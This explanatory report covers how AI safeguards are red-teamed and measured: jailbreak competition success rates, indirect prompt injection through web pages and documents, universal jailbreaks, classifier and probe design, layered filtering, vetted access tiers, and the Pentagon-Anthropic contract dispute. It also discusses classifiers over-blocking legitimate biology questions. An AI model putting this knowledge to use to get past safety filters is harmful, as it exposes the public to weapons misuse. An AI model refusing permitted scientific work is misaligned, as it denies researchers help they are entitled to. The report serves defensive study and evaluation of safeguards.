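A "success rate" can also refer to different things. If one attempt in a thousand works, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If 50 people each do this, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. The company could truthfully report a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, about 63% per attacker, or nearly 100% for the system.

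A public competition in 2025 produced real figures of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants attacked 22 models, some not yet public, from eight developers between 8 March and 6 April. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a forbidden result and detailed criteria for success. The scenarios covered leaks of confidential information, harmful objectives that override the agent's rules, prohibited content and prohibited actions. New scenarios appeared each week, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Prizes totalled $171,800. AI systems judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

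Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Each of the 22 models failed repeatedly, and on every target behaviour.

The competition's overall success rate was 12.7%, which Zou and colleagues calculated by dividing successes by user sessions. Dividing by attempts instead gives about 3.4%. Neither figure is the share of attackers who succeeded. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives that share for a smaller contest, analysing ten days in which 217 active players worked through 11 challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, which had defences in several steps.

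| Rate | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | How often a single try works | About 3.4% in the agent competition |
| Per session | Successes divided by user sessions | 12.7% in the agent competition |
| Per attacker | The share of people who get through | About 98% on the first challenge and 34% on the last, in the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed |
| Per harmful task | The share of forbidden behaviours that someone brought out | 100% for every model in the agent competition |
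| Per system | The share of systems that failed at least once | 22 of 22 in the agent competition |

The right measure depends on the harm. For rude answers, the share of attempts that succeed is a fair measure. For help with a biological weapon, a company should report whether anyone succeeded and how much work it took.

An average success rate can also hide a weakness to one type of attack. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when participants addressed the agent directly, but in 27.1% when the attack reached it through outside data such as a web page or a document. A company that tested only the chat window would have seen only the lower figure.

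After the competition, the organisers chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single query made a model break its rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. This is good evidence that sharing attacks helps attackers, because someone who starts with a collection of working attacks needs far fewer attempts than those who discovered them. Attacks that beat the stronger models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Zou and colleagues found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks.

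The figures may be too high. Some of the prize money rewarded the number of successes, so participants had a reason to repeat a working attack. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants already had practice, which may have raised its rate. The organisers used a stricter automated judge when they picked attacks for the later tests, so the 62,000 may include some doubtful cases. None of this affects the result per system, because no model came close to resisting every attack. Developers have since replaced these early-2025 models, and the exact rates do not apply to their successors.

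### Anthropic's automated attacker and its bug bounty

A clean result proves more when the attackers are better. Anthropic tried to measure how good its own red-teaming was through the Roadmap goal described earlier, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former Roadmap goals, gives the reasons for this goal and the details of the result.

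The bounty had hundreds of participants, but Anthropic expected that it might one day face more sophisticated attackers than a bounty could simulate, including state-sponsored groups with large teams. It had in mind a technical approach that would probably involve a lot of automation. The criterion was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

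Anthropic tested its automated red-teaming system on eight questions from the bounties of 20 April to 11 September 2026, using three generations of biological weapons classifiers. For each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged that this met the criterion and announced the result on 19 October.

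Luck is an unlikely explanation. An attack that works on one generation of a classifier may well work on the next, so the 24 pairs are not independent and it is safer to count only the eight questions. If the system and the best participant had equal chances on each question, the system would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight. Anthropic also compared the system with the best human submission each time, which is much harder to beat than the average one.

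The conditions of the comparison are harder to assess because Anthropic did not disclose how it scored the results, what access the system had, or whether the system could learn from earlier bounty submissions. If the system could see the classifiers' scores and the bounty participants could not, part of its advantage came from that access, which had also helped the government testers. The difference in time is also less impressive if many copies of the system ran at once, because 48 hours may then represent a huge number of attempts.

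The best submission also shows only part of what hundreds of people can do together. Participants may find five different ways past a classifier while the system finds one that scores higher than any of them. A developer would want to know about all five, because each needs a repair. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that Anthropic invited the participants in its 2025 programme. If it recruited the 2026 participants in a similar way, they do not represent every possible attacker, least of all a state-sponsored team.

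By the six questions for safety statements, the goal was clear about who would do what and by when, but it had no outside checker and no penalty beyond a poor grade from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's announcement of the result did not give outsiders enough detail to repeat the comparison, though the company has promised a more detailed blog post. The comparison also covered only biological weapons classifiers, although the goal included chemical ones. This is probably the more serious problem, because Anthropic declared the goal complete without mentioning chemical weapons.

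In its row on automated research, version 3.4 of the RSP applies a broader form of the same plan to Anthropic's "deployment safeguards" in general. GovAI reads the policy as committing Anthropic to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals once that threshold is met, but not to achieve them. The current list of goals, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October, has no new target for red-teaming. The closest goal is a system for investigating attacks with little or no human help, due by 1 January 2027.

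A strong automated attacker is useful whatever one thinks of the comparison. But the result measures how strong the attacker is. If anything, it is a reason to worry about the classifiers, because the same announcement implies that an automated attacker can get better results against them in two days than people did in months, and someone outside Anthropic may build a similar one.

### How much expert effort safeguards withstand

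AISI measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The better-protected one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, and the strength of the safeguards varied between models.

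Both findings are important, because saying only that every system failed would hide a large improvement, and "40 times stronger" on its own could make several hours sound like a long time. That may be true for a curious teenager, but a well-funded group can easily pay an expert for a week. The group also has to pay only once, because it can reuse a universal jailbreak until the developer notices.

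The factor of 40 comes from two models, so it does not mean that safeguards in general improve by that much every six months. It is also about a year old, and AISI had listed no second edition of the report among its posts by late November 2026. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That technique and Anthropic's result make hours of expert work a less reliable measure than it was in 2025, since attackers may replace expert hours with computing time.

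Money is a more stable unit because it can cover both. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, and that FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the effort it made. An attacker with a larger budget might still break those two, and one who doesn't care which model to use can choose the cheapest to break.

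### What a usable report states

A reader can make these judgements only if the organisers publish the necessary details. The table lists eight of these details and what Anthropic disclosed about each in its October announcement.

| Item | What the report should state | Anthropic's October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which model and safeguards the testers attacked, and whether customers use the same ones | Three generations of production classifiers, without names |
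| Access | What the testers could see and change | Nothing |
| Hours | The time spent and the number of attempts | 24 to 48 hours, but no number of attempts |
| Skill | Who attacked, and what experience they had | An automated system, compared with bounty participants |
| Success criterion | What counted as a success, and who graded it | Equal to or better than the best human submission; Anthropic judged the result without publishing the scoring |
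| Failures found | How many, and how serious | Wins and ties, but no number of jailbreaks |
| Repairs | What the developer changed | Nothing |
| Retest | Whether the old attacks still worked, and whether new ones did | Nothing |

The description of the version tested has to include the settings, because safeguards that are on in one place may be off in another. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models through a channel where a setting disabled both the blocking and the logging. Even a perfect red-team result for the public product would not have applied to that channel.

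The seriousness of a jailbreak is hard to compare across companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak zero to three points on each of four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the gain in ability matters most. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

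The forum measures the gain from a jailbreak against the tools already available, so the same jailbreak will score lower as other models improve or lose their safeguards. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for novel weapons avoids this weakness. A company that publishes a score on the forum's scale should also state which tools it compared against. Otherwise, readers may think a lower score means the model is safer when other tools have become more dangerous.

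The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping only some of the missing details private. Anthropic could publish how many of the jailbreaks it had fixed, and how many still worked when it retried them, without describing any of them.

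## Building guardrails and measuring how well they hold

The classifiers that bug bounty participants attack are only one kind of safeguard. A company can also check who its users are, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and look for misuse days after the model has answered.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a graduate student asks a commercial AI model how to grow a certain virus for a vaccine project. The service first looks up the account, because different customers may have different safeguards. An input classifier then scores the question. If the score is low, the question goes to the model, which may still refuse because of its training. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence. Slower software, and sometimes a person, may review the exchange later, and the company may then question the student or suspend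 the account.

| Layer | Information available | Possible decisions | What can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check and access tier | Identity, employer, stated purpose | Which safeguards apply | A false purpose or a stolen account |
| Input classifier | The question and the conversation before it | Pass, block or reroute the request | Harm that becomes clear only in the answer |
| Trained refusal | The whole conversation | Answer, answer in part or refuse | Jailbreaks |
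| Output classifier | The answer so far | Continue or stop | Harmful details that appear before the score rises |
| Later review | Stored exchanges, including many from one account | Report misuse or a new jailbreak | Anything the company didn't store, and the first harmful answer |
| Action against the account | The findings of the review | Warn, suspend or investigate | A banned user who opens another account |

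Anthropic outlined much the same sequence in October 2024, as a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards. Users don't have to wait for the later review, so it can take more computing time than the classifiers. For this review, Anthropic planned to have a small model scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. If staff found a new jailbreak and couldn't repair the classifiers immediately, they would strengthen the safety instructions in the model's prompt until they could.

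The review depends on stored data. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One reason was to find attacks spread across many requests, since a filter that scores one conversation at a time can't connect twenty harmless-looking questions from twenty conversations. Storing the data reduces customers' privacy somewhat, and Anthropic promised to log all human access to it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

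When a classifier flags a request, a service can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The student would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

### How a developer makes a classifier

A classifier begins with a written rule about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first generation of classifiers from such a rule, which the company calls a constitution. The published example, on chemical weapons, has one list of forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and another of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry and common medicines.

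The permitted list also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as one for help with a phishing scam. The classifier is supposed to let these through because other safeguards deal with them, so a low score means only that a request is acceptable under this particular rule. Training on examples from the permitted list improved detection by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned more precisely where the boundary lay.

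The developer then needs thousands of examples. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write questions on every subject in the lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. They removed any refusals and made variations of the rest by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For some classifiers they also had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless material from other sources, including questions from contractors, but did not use customers' conversations for this purpose.

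Both classifiers learn from these examples. The input classifier is a language model that learns to complete a sentence stating whether a conversation is harmful. The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge an unfinished answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far, to match the service, which can't undo a decision to stop an answer.

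Finally, the developer chooses a cut-off score. Suppose a team tests a classifier on 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests. At a cut-off of 0.5, it catches 98 attacks and blocks 1,000 harmless requests, while at 0.9 it catches 90 attacks and blocks 50 harmless requests. Because the same classifier can produce both results, a published block rate is of little use without the false positive rate at the same cut-off. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives first, then chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations with chatbots.

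Companies that can't build their own classifiers have had public tools since at least 2023. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers program rules around a language model, and Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that classifies both inputs and outputs. A 2024 version of Llama Guard also handles images. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that takes the developer's written policy as part of its input, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier. Whichever tool a company chooses, it has to measure the errors on its own traffic. A hospital's chatbot, for instance, receives many harmless questions about overdoses and poisons that a classifier could flag by mistake.

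### The 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 estimated hours | 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No jailbreak answered all ten test questions | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
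| Refusals | About 44% of traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Computing cost | High, with no published figure | 23.7% more than without classifiers |

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine included qualifying answers to more than six questions, but none did for all ten. When the researchers required full detail, no report had qualifying answers to more than five. Many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested, because a long, rambling answer could score points by mentioning the right subjects.

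The 3,000 hours of human testing are impressive, but the filter tested refused 44% of traffic, which is too much for a usable product. The results are therefore weak evidence about any version Anthropic could have sold. The later version was practical, but its block rate was measured with automated attacks, and people who adapt to a system usually find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts misses.

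For a week in February 2025, Anthropic did let the public attack a system covering chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One team found the universal jailbreak mentioned earlier. The figure of 339 participants includes only those who passed at least one level, out of 13,960 people who tried.

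The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

The later version's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic reports that it was not statistically significant. When the researchers applied similar methods to the prototype's broader rule, which also covered other weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

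The classifiers wrongly flagged specialists' questions much more often than the average user's. They flagged 1.5% of a general set of chemistry exam questions, but 26% of a set written to challenge experts. Expert-level questions are a tiny share of all traffic, so they barely affect the overall rate of wrong flags. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attacks.

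To connect their results to real danger, Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a many-step process. They assumed that someone with an unguarded AI model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers in place, the person gets full help 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. With only half the detail, the chance of success at that step falls to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% (0.95^50) to about two in a million (0.77^50). Their own simulations gave a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

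They present this calculation only as an illustration. It doesn't account for people who fail at a step and ask again, but it does show that an imperfect filter may still stop someone who needs dozens of correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong.

### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers scored the user's question and the model's answer separately. Further testing found attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this, first with a method that needed more computation and then with one that needed much less.

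The researchers began with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. It cut the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities by about half but needed 50% more computing than the previous system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which scored everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier didn't refuse anything itself, it could raise many false alarms without annoying users.

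In the final system, a "linear probe" replaces the small classifier. While a model produces text, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, because otherwise one odd word could stop a harmless answer. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier, and the final decision depends on both:

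final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

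A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. Anthropic estimates the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in strength is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no stronger than the previous generation, testers would still find this few or fewer about 15% of the time, assuming every query was equally likely to find one.

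Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase that Sharma and colleagues measured in 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation in their own comparison, so the fall is about one third. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

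Attacks that get past the filters can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack on the older classifiers and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that damage the answers less. Determined attackers have defeated published defences, including the version with two classifiers in sequence.

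Anthropic's staff wrote both studies and chose the questions, the grading method and the definition of success. HackerOne helped run the bounties, and outside groups attacked various versions, but the published rates are Anthropic's own.

### Ten harmful requests in ten million

Even a very accurate filter will mostly stop harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

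- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine. If the company suspended every account that set off the filter, it would punish thousands of innocent people to stop nine or ten harmful requests.

Now suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged requests only. It clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones:

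- True alarms: 9.5 × 0.95, or about 9
- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

About one in twelve of the 109 alarms is now genuine, and a small team could read them all. Because the second check runs on only 0.1% of the traffic, it can be slow and expensive. But the service now misses about one harmful request on average, up from half of one. That trade-off is worthwhile if the harm is an insulting message, but not if it is a biological weapon.

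The company can recover some of the loss by making the first filter more sensitive. If that filter flagged 5% of harmless requests and caught 99% of harmful ones, the same second check would leave about 5,000 false alarms and 9.4 true ones. Anthropic's 2026 system works roughly this way. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the system refuses 0.05% of all requests, or 5,000 in every 10 million.

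### When layers fail together

In the example, the second filter clears 99% of the first filter's false alarms. That figure may be too optimistic if both use the same clues. A vaccine researcher's question may set off the first filter because it names a dangerous virus, and a second filter trained on the same examples may react to the name too. If the second filter cleared only half the false alarms, 5,000 would remain instead of 100.

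Shared weaknesses also matter when any one of several layers can stop a request, as with an input classifier, a trained refusal and an output classifier. If each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. If they all missed the same attacks, one in ten would. The true figure is usually between these, and attackers push it towards one in ten by adjusting a prompt until it gets past every layer.

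Sharma and colleagues compared layers of protection using a sample of prompts from their bug bounty. A model without safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate was low, probably because participants had changed their questions to get past the filters. Safety training reduced it only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Claude's trained refusals added little protection against these prompts, though they may still stop people who ask directly for something harmful.

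It helps to combine layers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute. A company with more money to spend on safeguards may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another one like its best.

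A fault outside the classifiers can also disable several layers at once. During the bug bounty on Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. In the contractor channel described earlier, one setting turned off both the filters and the logging, so later review could not make up for the missing filters.

### The cost of over-blocking

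Much of the burden of Anthropic's false positives falls on biologists. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wants "zero tolerance" for biological weapons, and that "very low false negatives means having significant false positives". He said biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are. Amodei, a biologist himself, finds this frustrating but intends to continue. He cited worrying results in trials of how much AI helps people with biology, and said Anthropic had blocked what may have been attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

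He is right about the trade-off for any one classifier, as the cut-off example shows. But a developer can also train a better classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

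After the August update, someone asking about a lab result or revising for an exam should rarely notice the filter. But Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. The filter is hard to narrow because the same knowledge can be used for research and for harm. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom.

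The 85% figure covers only one side of the trade-off, since switching the classifier off would have achieved a 100% reduction. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how many such requests the old and new versions missed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier rather than a more permissive rule.

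Averages can also make over-blocking look milder than it is. At launch, the safeguards on Fable 5 affected fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but they sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. A company has to measure refusals among scientists to know how its filters affect them.

Users can report mistakes only if they know a filter has acted. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic says it had made some safeguards invisible because it could then aim them more narrowly, with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected more false positives until it had improved the classifiers. Users who think the company has flagged a request by mistake can send feedback or file an appeal.

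Anthropic made a similar choice with a later model, Fable 5.1. According to the system card, the company left a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Over-blocking can reduce safety as well as convenience. A scientist who keeps getting refusals may move to a competitor with weaker filters, leaving the stricter company with less income and less influence over how people use AI. Strict filters may still be worthwhile for the few subjects where one missed request could kill many people, but companies would find it hard to justify the same strictness for every subject.

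### Different safeguards for vetted users

A company can reduce false alarms without weakening the public filter by giving vetted users a more permissive one. Suppose professional biologists account for 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example. If three-quarters of those alarms involve people who join a vetting programme, 6,000 disappear. The public filter still catches 9.5 of the ten harmful requests, provided none of them came from a vetted user.

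Anthropic already does this with Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives professionals access to Claude models whose safeguards permit more biology.

Its arrangements for cybersecurity are more detailed. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced a programme with three tiers, CNA reports:

- Defense covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply.
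- Red Team adds authorised attacks on computer systems, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialized has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets these members together with the US government.

The tiers exist because the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. A classifier can't determine from the text alone whether someone asking for a way into a power company's network works for that company. The person's employer, contract and record of past work are better evidence.

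Early results suggest that vetted access can do a lot of good. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of some participants, and Anthropic considers it an undercount. Defenders would have missed some of these vulnerabilities, or found them later, if Anthropic had kept its strongest cyber models from everyone.

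Vetting has its own false positives and false negatives. An honest researcher at a small university, or in a country where Anthropic has few contacts, may find it harder to prove their identity than an employee of a large company would. A vetted employee may misuse their access, or a thief may take over the account. Either would then face fewer filters than a member of the public. More permissive tiers should therefore come with closer monitoring. CNA reports that each of Anthropic's three tiers has its own security controls.

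### Why these guardrails do not travel with released weights

Almost all of these protections depend on the company running the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer then has no account to check or suspend and no record of the conversations to review. Anthropic describes its classifiers as "separate AI systems", so a copy of the main model's weights would not include them.

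Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use any classifiers the developer publishes alongside it. A hospital running the model for its patients would have good reason to filter harmful answers, but a person who wanted those answers would leave the classifiers out. The same applies to a probe, because whoever runs the model decides whether to compute the probe's score and what to do when it is high.

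Trained refusals do stay in the model, but its new owner can try to train them away. The developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, or to erase it afterwards with "unlearning" techniques. Sharma and colleagues note that unlearning often leaves some of the knowledge behind and that filtering is inflexible. Filtering can also remove information that legitimate scientists need, and no access programme can then restore it.

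Tests of a hosted service's safeguards are little help in deciding whether to release a model's weights. A capability evaluation with the safeguards off is more useful, especially if the testers also retrain the model. If the result is alarming, the developer can still offer the model only as a hosted service with safeguards. It loses that option once it releases the weights, because it can't recall the copies.

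Keeping the weights private doesn't fully solve the problem either. A competitor can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, which is called distillation, and then release the result without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Fable 5's distillation classifier, which passes suspicious requests to a weaker model.

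## Guardrails as contract terms and political promises

The guardrails described so far are technical, but the most public dispute over AI guardrails in 2026 was about two contract restrictions that no software enforced. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the parties were Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. People in such disputes often don't specify which sense of "guardrail" they mean, so readers have to work it out.

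### What Anthropic's terms excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

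Judge Rita Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her reason is that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

A technical limit is much harder to overlook. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. The Department of Defense, by contrast, could have broken the usage policy without Anthropic finding out.

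### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

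Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance ban because he believed AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. If an agency lawfully held millions of separate records that its analysts would never have time to combine, a model could turn them into profiles of individual Americans, perhaps without breaking any law. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit this, but Anthropic's ban might not.

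The two sides also meant different things by "guardrail". In a January essay, Amodei called for guardrails against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", meaning limits on what governments do with AI. Lin uses the word for the contract terms Amodei proposed that month. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, was worried about technical guardrails. He distrusted Anthropic partly because it could "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both sides could read the terms Amodei was offering, but Michael feared that the company might build a restriction into the software without telling anyone.

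### The government's measures

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

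The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and in early March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

In a four-page memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later said Anthropic had told the department in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either ban. This is a serious practical objection because an officer in combat can't wait for a supplier's permission. But two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei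 that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a threat.

Government lawyers later described a narrower measure than the one Hegseth had announced. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

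### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was using it. The department also tested each new model before use. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

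The second law dates from 2018 and covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that a supplier could be a supply chain risk even if its intentions were good. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

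The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to reach a deployed model, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and the department could not keep using old versions forever. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges worried that a restriction in the contract could become a refusal in the next model.

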